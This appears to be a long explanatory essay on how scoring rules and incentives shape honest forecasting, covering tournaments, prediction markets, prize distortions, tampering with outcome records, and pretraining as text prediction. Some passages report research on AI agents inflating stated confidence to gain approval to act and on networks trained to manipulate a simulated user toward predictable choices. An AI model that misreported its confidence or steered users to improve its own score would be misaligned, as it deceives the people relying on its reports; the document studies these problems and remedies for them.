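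The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain. They didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, so they hadn't just been lucky. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, also found that skill was consistent over time and that people with more cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness forecast better. But the superforecasters also had talented teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues leave open how well the superforecasters would have done without the title.

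### The effect of being scored

None of these comparisons measures the effect of scoring, because everyone in the tournament received a score. Forecasters who answered enough questions were paid $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters gained status through leaderboards that showed the top 10% in each group.

The experts in Tetlock's earlier study did poorly. He had promised them anonymity and announced no winners, but the people and questions also differed from those in the tournament, so the comparison doesn't show whether the incentives made the difference.

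Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In June 2021 they paid people recruited online $5 each to forecast what ten quantities, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, would be at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 423 of them to a group in which the five most accurate would each win $100, though a prize for rank creates incentives of its own. They told another 433 that nobody would score their forecasts and that five people drawn at random would each win $100. The total prize money was the same, but only the first group had to be accurate to win it.

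The typical scored forecaster's error was 0.19 standard deviations smaller than the typical unscored forecaster's. A separate group of 17 superforecasters did better than both groups. Scoring gave ordinary people a reason to be accurate, but it closed only about a third of the gap between the unscored group and the superforecasters.

Scoring appeared to have a larger effect when the researchers included people's stated uncertainty. For each question, people gave five numbers, ranging from one they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The researchers added up the squared distance of each number from the outcome. But Gneiting and Raftery show that such a measure is improper, because a forecaster does best by giving her average estimate for all five numbers. Overly narrow ranges could therefore explain some of the larger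 effect, so the result for the middle estimate is more trustworthy.

The experiment is better evidence about effort than about honesty. Few people have reason to lie about next month's temperature. The scored group spent a median of 41 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the unscored group, and consulted more sources. The inflation surveys by Rholes and Wabitsch are better evidence about honesty, because partisans did have a reason to misreport, and paying them for accuracy brought their forecasts much closer together.

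Scores also help people learn. Mellers and colleagues found that the project's forecasters were well calibrated overall and compared them with meteorologists and expert bridge players, who also get quick, clear feedback. The forecasters' calibration was worst when they claimed certainty. Answers they gave a 100% chance were right only about 70% of the time early in the forecasting period and about 90% of the time in a question's last days. Mellers and colleagues attribute these errors to a failure to update.

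### Markets and plain questions

Economists have often argued that people reveal their beliefs more reliably when they bet than when they answer questions. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $100, if an event happens. A price of $60 for that contract can be read as a 60% chance of the event. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

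In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) compared a prediction market's prices with its traders' stated beliefs on 113 questions in the tournament's third year. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers to the market and asked them to state their own probability each time they placed an order.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
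| Most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, moved towards 0% or 100% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of market price and final combined belief | 0.105 |

The stated beliefs, when suitably combined, were at least as accurate as the prices. Their 0.009 advantage could be due to chance, and is about the same as the gain from raising the probability given to the right answer from 66.3% to 67.6%. Averaging prices with beliefs was significantly more accurate, in the statistical sense, than using prices alone, so people's answers contained information that their trades had not put into the price.

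Beliefs did best months before a question closed, and prices did best just before the end. This fits an earlier finding that traders are reluctant to tie up money for long, even on a bet they expect to win.

The result counts against the strong view that answers are worthless unless people bet on them. But it doesn't show whether money makes a difference, because the traders were also playing for status and received a flat $250. They had no reason to misreport and were unusually motivated. They also saw the market's prices before stating their beliefs, so the poll benefited from the market.

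The table also shows how much the poll depended on past outcomes. Without weights for past accuracy, recent beliefs scored 0.125, which was worse than the market. The researchers had to score earlier answers to calculate those weights, so the poll needed a record of who had been right even though it didn't use bets.

### Does forecasting moderate political views?

Tetlock and colleagues hoped that tournaments would also make political debate less polarised. Someone who says that a policy "might" cause a disaster can mean a chance of 10% or 90%, and can claim afterwards that the disaster almost happened or is still coming. A tournament makes her choose a number, which is then scored against the outcome. In his column *Why good forecasters become better people* (2018), Tim Harford remarks that pundits face no such discipline, since people usually forget bad forecasts and a pundit can rely on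 one spectacular success for years.

Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes looked for this effect in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018). According to a summary by the forecasting company Good Judgment, people who actively forecast US domestic events in a two-year tournament had less polarised policy preferences than people who didn't forecast. They also described their own politics as more moderate, and some evidence suggested that they saw the other side as more moderate too.

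If tournaments made forecasters' political attitudes more moderate, they changed beliefs as well as reports. Debating competitions had the opposite effect, because having to argue for a side pulled people towards it. But moderate people may be more willing to spend two years forecasting political events, so unless people are randomly assigned to forecast, the difference could have existed from the start. Harford's title is also stronger than a difference in political attitudes can support.

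### What a score cannot supply

A tournament can score only questions with a clear answer that arrives in time to matter. The project's questions closed within 418 days at most. Policymakers often have other questions, such as whether a mask mandate would reduce deaths in a pandemic. Asking forecasters how many people will die if the government orders masks, and how many if it doesn't, won't answer this, because governments are more likely to order masks when an epidemic is bad. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate. Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same, but nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy.

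AI forecasting systems face the same limit. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well they do on conditional ones. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant.

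Even on questions that a tournament can score, a proper rule gets people to report what they believe but doesn't tell them anything about the world. The project split the Brier score into parts that show this:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Variability depends on how often the events happen, which forecasters can't control. Resolution is higher when a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Someone who always forecasts the average rate has no resolution, however honest and well calibrated she is. Greater resolution accounted for much of the superforecasters' lead.

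Sometimes the available information favors the wrong answer. One question asked whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20%, the usual rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. A single score is weak evidence of skill, so tournaments need many questions.

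Scoring forecasters on many questions doesn't help much if they make the same mistake on all of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

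Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but it had solved 94% by September. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were also far off, with a median estimate that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem.

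Nothing suggests that the superforecasters were hiding what they believed. They had earned their title on geopolitical questions, where little often changes over three months, and part of the project's training warned against predicting too much change. Such habits would have led them to underestimate AI progress when it sped up. Todd gives a similar reason for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one.

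Company leaders came closest, although they benefit when investors expect fast progress. Their accuracy doesn't show that rewards from an audience are a good guide to the truth, because the optimistic answer happened to be nearly right. The forecasts also all depend on the pace of AI progress, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to many separate tests. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and Todd reports none.

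### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions that will never have an answer, or won't have one for decades. They divide people with good forecasting records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with closer predictions earning more. This is a form of peer prediction, but it depends on choosing the right peers.

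In a hypothetical contest, three forecasters have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. Each is an equilibrium, because anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one forecaster always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win.

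In a more general version, a forecaster cares both about being right and about matching the others. She does best by reporting a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects the others to say, as in the economist's column, except that her audience is the other forecasters. If she thinks a policy would save 10,000 lives, expects the others to say 30,000, and gives matching three times the weight of being right, she reports 25,000. She is fully honest only when the two estimates are equal. Karger and colleagues argue that they will be equal if she believes the others are unbiased and know as much as she does.

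A forecaster might know something the other team doesn't, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers should keep the teams anonymous.

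The June 2021 experiment included a third group, of 428 people, who could win $100 by coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. Their middle estimates were as accurate as those of the people scored on outcomes. But the superforecasters could win money for being right about events that would happen within a month, so forecasters trying to match them had good reason to look for the truth. On a question that nobody will ever settle, both the superforecasters and the forecasters matching them would be predicting people who are also only trying to match others.

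Karger and colleagues tried the method on such questions in the summer of 2020. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without various policies. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked 13 policies and combinations of policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their favourite combined a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year.

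Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. They found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had rated as the best single policy. The teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, which the researchers could compare with the official count. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but the count was nearly 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they could agree and still be wrong.

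In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though their estimates of the difference averaged only 15%.

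## How scored forecasting can still reward misreporting

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that a forecaster wants the lowest average penalty and that nothing else depends on her forecast. Few real forecasters are in that position. Tournaments usually give prizes to the top-ranked forecasters, clients and employers read the forecasts, and officials act on them. Any of these can give a forecaster a reason to misreport what she believes, even when the scoring formula is proper.

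### Prizes for first place

Suppose 20 forecasters all think an event has a 70% chance of happening. The best Brier score wins a prize, and people who tie share it equally. If everyone enters 70%, each can expect 5% of the prize. If one of them enters 100% instead, she wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, so her expected share rises to 70%. Her expected Brier score gets worse, going from 0.21 to 0.30 (lower is better), but the prize depends only on who comes first.

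The others can reason the same way. One stable result is that 14 of the 20 enter 100% and six enter 0%. Each of the 14 then has a 70% chance of winning a fourteenth of the prize, and each of the six has a 30% chance of winning a sixth. Either way, the expected share is 5% of the prize, and anyone who switched sides or entered a number in between would expect less. The entries still average 70%, but no one has entered what they believe.

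*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from Kaggle, which runs machine-learning contests. The winner of its 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would enter. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The Good Judgment Project also rewarded rank, since becoming a superforecaster brought a title and paid travel to a conference.

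Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy in a competition for a single prize unless chance helps to decide the winner. There are only so many possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so some changes to a forecast make no difference to who wins. They therefore propose a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

(1 − B + A) / n

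where B is her own Brier penalty and A is the average penalty of the others. She can't affect A, so she does best by keeping her expected B as low as possible, which means reporting what she believes. In the example, an honest forecaster has a 5% chance of winning. If she enters 100% while the others are honest, her chance is 5.45% if the event happens and 2.45% if it doesn't, which averages 4.55%.

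The drawback is that the result depends mostly on luck. Someone who knew the answer for certain and competed with 19 people who said 50% would have only a 6.25% chance of winning. With many questions, organisers can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if forecasters think the questions are unrelated, which would rule out two questions about the same war.

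Organisers rarely use such lotteries. Many give the prize to the highest score and assume that honesty is the best strategy if there are enough questions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is wrong for a forecaster who is far ahead. Suppose she knows which outcome of each of 32 events has a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she honestly says 90%, she beats them when the likelier outcome occurs at least 23 times. If she says 70%, 20 times is enough. Saying 70% lowers her score on average but makes her more likely to win.

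She has little to gain by misreporting in this example, because honesty already gives her a 99.9% chance of winning. The result shows that a forecaster's best entry can be far from what she believes, however many questions there are, but being honest may barely reduce her chance of winning.

Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two contestants will be nearly honest. Each must think she has a real chance of winning and be unsure about both the outcomes and the other's reports. Her chance of winning then rises almost in a straight line with her score, so the report that is best for her score is nearly best for her chance of winning. These conditions suit contests with a moderate number of questions, because a long contest makes it clear who is better. The proof doesn't extend to more than two contestants, and in the single-question contests that the paper solves exactly, the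 incentive to exaggerate grows with the number of contestants.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much forecasters can gain by misreporting. They gave one forecaster perfect knowledge of the probabilities behind five questions and had her compete with 30 less informed players. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she was honest and 17.3% of the time when she misstated her uncertainty on two questions. With more than about ten questions, distorting one answer helped her much less. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful players took the question closest to 50% and changed their answer at random to 0% or 100%. Honest players with the same skill reached the top five less often than unskilled players.

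On some platforms, the score itself was faulty. In 2021 Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged a forecaster's Brier penalties over the time a question was open, so each day counted for more if the question closed early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer no. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says r for the first two weeks and zero afterwards expects a penalty of

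0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

This is lowest when r is 74%, even though she believes the probability is 10%. The platform could fix the problem by giving each day the same weight whether or not the question closes early.

The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out this flaw during the original intelligence tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. The flaw can favour moving forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so it may explain part of the benefit the Good Judgment Project found from adjusting its combined forecasts this way. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small.

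Metaculus, another forecasting site, already weighted days correctly in 2021, but some of its tournaments paid only the top few forecasters. It introduced new scores in late 2023, and later tournaments divided the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. This spreads the money among more forecasters but still rewards taking risks. A forecaster with an even chance of scoring 0 or 20 earns, on average, about twice as much as one who is sure to score 10.

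Even a correct score won't encourage honest forecasts if a forecaster doesn't care about points she will receive years later. On CSET-Foretell, a top-1% forecaster commented on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He wrote that a yes would earn him a lot of points, while a no would probably come only in five years, when he would no longer care.

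### Reputation and approval

Lotteries don't remove the incentive to become famous. Forecasters can enter many competitions and publicise only their successes, so Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous. Professional forecasters can't stay anonymous, though, because they need clients to know how good they are.

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen model clients who judge a forecaster's skill by comparing her forecast with the outcome. She wants them to think that her private information was close to the truth, but she expects the truth to lie somewhere between that information and what everyone already expected. If clients take her forecasts at face value, she does best to shade her forecasts towards the common expectation. Once clients understand this, shading no longer fools them, and her forecasts become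 vague instead of biased. In a contest with a single winner, by contrast, forecasters exaggerate how much they differ from each other. The same person might therefore stay close to the consensus when writing to clients and move away from it in a tournament.

Weather forecasters and their viewers learn every day whether the forecast was right. Yet in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel, a US commercial broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers blame the forecaster if they get wet after a forecast of sunshine, but are pleased by an unexpectedly dry day. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of news, outlets have more reason to be honest when readers learn the truth. Learning the truth does less to encourage honesty if the audience minds one kind of error much more than the other.

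Sometimes a forecast also decides whether the forecaster gets something she wants. Suppose an engineer tells her manager how likely her project is to succeed, and he approves it if the probability is high enough. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses this problem, mainly for AI agents that state their confidence and then receive permission to act. In its main example, a project is worth approving if it has at least a 40% chance of success. The engineer will receive a Brier penalty, and she values approval as much as avoiding a penalty of 0.09.

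If an engineer exaggerates by d, her expected penalty rises by d², so she is willing to exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get a project approved. If the manager approves every project with a stated chance of at least 40%, engineers who believe the chance is 10% will say 40%. If he requires 70%, engineers who believe the chance is at least 40% will say 70% or more, and for the others the penalty will outweigh the benefit of approval, so he approves exactly the right projects.

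The forecasts are still false, because everyone who believes the chance is between 40% and 70% says 70%. If all beliefs in that range are equally common, projects with a stated chance of 70% succeed only 55% of the time. This doesn't hurt the manager, but it would mislead an insurer who used the same numbers. The exaggeration also takes time to detect from the results, and detecting one half as large takes about four times as many outcomes.

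Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in this setting, any rule that approves exactly the right projects on the basis of the forecasts gives some people a reason to misreport. The manager could restore honesty by charging the engineer exactly what approval is worth to her, but he would need to know that value, which he also needs to set the right threshold. If approval is worth twice what he thinks, a threshold of 70% lets through projects with a 28% chance of success. If it is worth more to her than avoiding a penalty of 0.36, no threshold works, because an engineer whose project has just under a 40% chance of success would be willing to claim certainty to get it approved.

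### Bets on what the record will say

Scoring also requires a record of what happened, and people with enough money at stake may try to change that record. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. Users of Polymarket, a prediction market, had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile didn't count as a strike under the market's rules.

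In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes how strangers began asking him to write that only debris had fallen. Someone circulated a forged email in which he seemed to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian to change the report. A man who called himself Haim said he and others stood to lose $900,000, and threatened Fabian's life. Fabian didn't change his report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

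A Washington Post reporter reviewed messages from Haim for *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. Fabian told the Post that he had considered giving in, because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. Bettors had about $200,000 at stake at the end of 10 March and wagered another $7 million over the following days as they argued about the outcome. Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency token, so the late bettors were predicting that vote rather than a missile strike.

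The record used to score a forecast can also come from an instrument. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that Polymarket users twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris in April 2026, and that France's weather agency filed a complaint about suspected tampering with a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that betting on such contracts was more than double its usual volume that month. The heavy betting and unexpected readings are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that anyone tampered with the sensor.

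Traders can also profit from false information without changing the outcome. Sempere and Lawsen describe how an obscure firm called Delphi Analytica published an apparently fake poll in 2017 that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's sitting senator. The price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before partly recovering. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at the lower price.

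ProPublica, an investigative newsroom in the United States, changed its code of ethics to address prediction markets, partly because it feared that readers would suspect its journalists of betting on the news (Sorbara, 2026, *Why We Changed Our Code of Ethics to Address Prediction Markets*). Such rules can stop reporters from betting on their own stories, but they can't protect reporters from pressure from strangers who have bet on them. Markets could reduce that danger by settling bets on several independent sources, so that changing one report would not be enough to win.

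### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster can change an event without threats or tampering if someone acts on her forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecaster says 90%, these patients get extra care and 20% die, but if she says 20%, they don't get it and 90% die. Any number she gives will be wrong. She gets her best Brier score by saying exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger extra care, so 90% of the patients die.

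The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and score whichever applies. She can now be honest, but she still scores better by lying. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p). In an ordinary tournament her forecasts can't change p, but here they can, because the hospital uses them to choose the care. If she gives both forecasts honestly, the hospital provides extra care and she expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she says that 95% would die even with extra care, the hospital withholds it, so nobody discovers the lie. She is then scored only on her honest forecast of 90% without extra care, and expects a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

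Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If a decision-maker relies on one forecaster and always chooses the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts and the right choice. One remedy is to choose at random occasionally, so that every forecast has some chance of being scored, but a hospital can hardly withhold care at random to test its forecaster. Another is to pay the forecaster according to how good the results are, but this requires the decision-maker to put a value on every possible result, which is often difficult.

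Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and pay each the difference between her score and the other's, which makes the payments zero-sum. If their forecasts are the same, both get zero whichever treatment the hospital chooses, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable one. Suppose one says that 95% of patients would die with extra care, the other honestly says 20%, and the hospital goes by the more hopeful forecast for each treatment. It provides the extra care, and the liar's expected penalty is 0.56 higher than her rival's. If both tell the same lie, either can gain by telling the truth.

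Hudson proves that the hospital then chooses the right treatment in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scores can achieve this if outcomes count alike. A prize for first place leads to exaggeration, but this competition doesn't, because the payment depends on the gap between the scores and not just on which is better.

To test the idea, Hudson trained neural networks to predict the results of eight possible actions in a small artificial environment. A simulated user tended to choose the actions with the best predicted results, and the training deliberately let the networks improve their scores by influencing that choice. Networks trained on an ordinary score became very accurate about the actions the user chose, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving.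 Networks trained on zero-sum scores became more accurate across all the actions, and the user's results kept improving.

In the zero-sum training, each network competed with either an identical copy of itself or a slightly different version, made by switching off parts of the network at random. Hudson also trained networks this way after they had learned to manipulate the user. Competition between slightly different versions reduced the manipulation faster and further than just removing the incentive for it.

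The experiment shows that the method can work where manipulation is rewarded, but not how often ordinary training would produce such manipulation. A model that learns only from past events can't improve its score by changing them. It could still influence outcomes once people act on its forecasts, for example if it learned to choose its predictions by searching for the best expected score.

Hudson's proof also assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters know different things, and rewarding them by the difference in their scores gives each a reason to withhold information from the other. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising it was better not to share. In the Good Judgment Project, people forecast more accurately in teams that shared information. A hospital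 that makes its forecasters compete may therefore get more honest but less well-informed forecasts.

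## Pretraining: a score for predicting what people write

Pretraining trains a neural network to forecast text. The penalty for each word is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the word the writer used. This is the logarithmic score, so the network minimizes its expected penalty by giving each possible word its real chance of appearing.

Pretraining rewards a model for accurately predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. A forecasting tournament instead scores predictions against what happens in the world.

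### A myth in 40% of texts

Take the sentence "From the moon, the Great Wall of China is", and suppose that 40% of texts continue it with "visible", which is a myth, and 60% with "invisible". A model that gives the myth a probability of q expects a penalty of

−0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to the myth | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite |
| 1% | 1.85 |
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
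| 90% | 1.42 |

A model scores best when it gives the myth a 40% probability. A model that gives it 1% scores worse than one that gives it 90%.

If developers have the trained model pick words at random according to their probabilities, it will repeat the myth 40% of the time. If they have it always pick the most likely word, it will never repeat this myth, but it will always repeat one that 60% of texts contain. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tested language models on questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, and found that the models of the time often gave the same false answers.

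### The collection as a survey

Like a survey, the model captures the distribution of stated opinion, including whatever the writers misreported. Some of the 40% may know that the wall is invisible from the moon but think their readers will enjoy the story. Others may repeat a claim because it suits their party, as survey respondents do. The penalty depends only on the words, so the myth has the same effect on the model whether or not the writer believes it. A text collection is also a badly drawn sample, because it counts prolific writers and widely copied articles many times, while a pollster counts each person once.

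The network is closer to someone predicting a survey's results than to a respondent, whose reward is the same whatever she says. The Bayesian truth serum pays respondents partly for predicting what share of people will choose each answer. For one-word answers, that part of the score is the pretraining penalty with its sign reversed, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the prediction. The serum also pays respondents for their own answers, but pretraining has no such component, so it never rewards the network for giving an opinion of its own.

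### Predicting text takes knowledge

Pretraining differs from a survey because a pollster can count answers without knowing anything about the subject, while a network often needs knowledge to predict text well. For example, being able to do a sum helps it predict the last line of the worked solution, and knowing the capital of Burkina Faso helps it predict the next word after "The capital of Burkina Faso is".

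Recognising what kind of writer produced the text also helps. Suppose half of the texts about the Great Wall come from careful writers, 10% of whom repeat the myth, and half from careless ones, 70% of whom do. The overall share is still 40%, but telling the two kinds of writer apart lowers a model's average penalty from 0.67 to 0.47. Training therefore favours a network that picks up signs of reliability from earlier sentences and adjusts its predictions to match.

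Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that this is one reason language models internally represent true and false statements differently. They trained small networks on pairs of invented facts that were either both correct or both random. The networks first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, developed an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones. In ordinary pretrained models, a false statement early in a text also affected later predictions.

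The researchers looked for the same clustering in news articles. Among events that annotators had labelled with certainty, about 2% were labelled false, and two false ones appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only indirect evidence, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is right. In the experiment with invented facts, "true" also meant only the most common version, so this kind of signal might not expose a myth that most writers believe.

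*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether language models favor correct solutions over equally common wrong ones. Small models learned from math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the model gave the correct solution about 49%. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the figures were roughly 55–57% for random errors and 50% for a consistent rule.

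Popular myths are more like the consistent rule, since people repeat them in similar form. Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because in Krestnikov's experiments one consistent rule of a different type did lose ground to the truth. Those models were also trained only on these problems. A large model's training text includes facts about eyesight and distances, which may provide other evidence against the claim that anyone could see a wall from the moon.

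### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A regularly overconfident network could easily reduce its penalty. If it gives 70% to continuations that are right 60% of the time, its average penalty in those cases is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673, and long training tends to produce improvements this simple.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the argument precise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability. If scaling those probabilities up or down together would not reduce the loss, the model produces these responses, in total, exactly as often as they occur in the training text. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gave every possible response the same probability would meet it, even if it had learned nothing from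 the training text.

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, whose plots Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning.

A more recent study covers many more models and lets them answer in their own words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple ran over 650 evaluations on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and grouped answers that meant the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. If 35 of the 50 answers were Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They then compared confidence with accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

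Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many models that had gone through further training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Reasoning step by step made base models underconfident in mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated in this way only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. On a hard problem, it can't do that until it has done the reasoning.

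These results come from comparing models' answers with the truth, but pretraining only rewards predicting text. Predicting text usually gives true answers on trivia and arithmetic because people who write about them are usually right. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that calibration may fail on TruthfulQA, where what people write is often false. If 60% of texts repeat each of 100 myths, a perfect predictor of text will give each myth a probability of 60%, even though all 100 are false.

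### Errors from flawless text

Copying accounts for some of a base model's false statements, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if everything in its training text were true. They do this by comparing writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task are true ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do the task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

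error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

where δ is the miscalibration at that threshold. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to judge it and will seldom misspell a word. Birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model has no way to tell the true date from the 364 false ones, and will almost certainly write a false one if it writes a date at all.

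The estimate of how often this happens uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the species in a naturalist's sample turn up only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen yet. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up in further text will be new to the model. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. These errors come mainly from birthdays the model has never seen, and it may have memorised every birthday that appeared once.

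The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know". But writers who mention a person's birthday usually give the date, so a model that wrote "I don't know" more often than they do would predict text less well.

The 20% is also a simplification, because the full theorem subtracts several terms, one of which depends on the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples and 8% with a million, but it gives no guarantee with 10,000.

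The theorem doesn't show that language models must make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of questions and answers, which said "I don't know" to everything else, would never do so. It would be a poor predictor of text, and the theorem implies only that a model without such errors can't be calibrated in their sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, says directly that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. (The researchers blame the survival of these errors after later training largely on how developers grade tests.)

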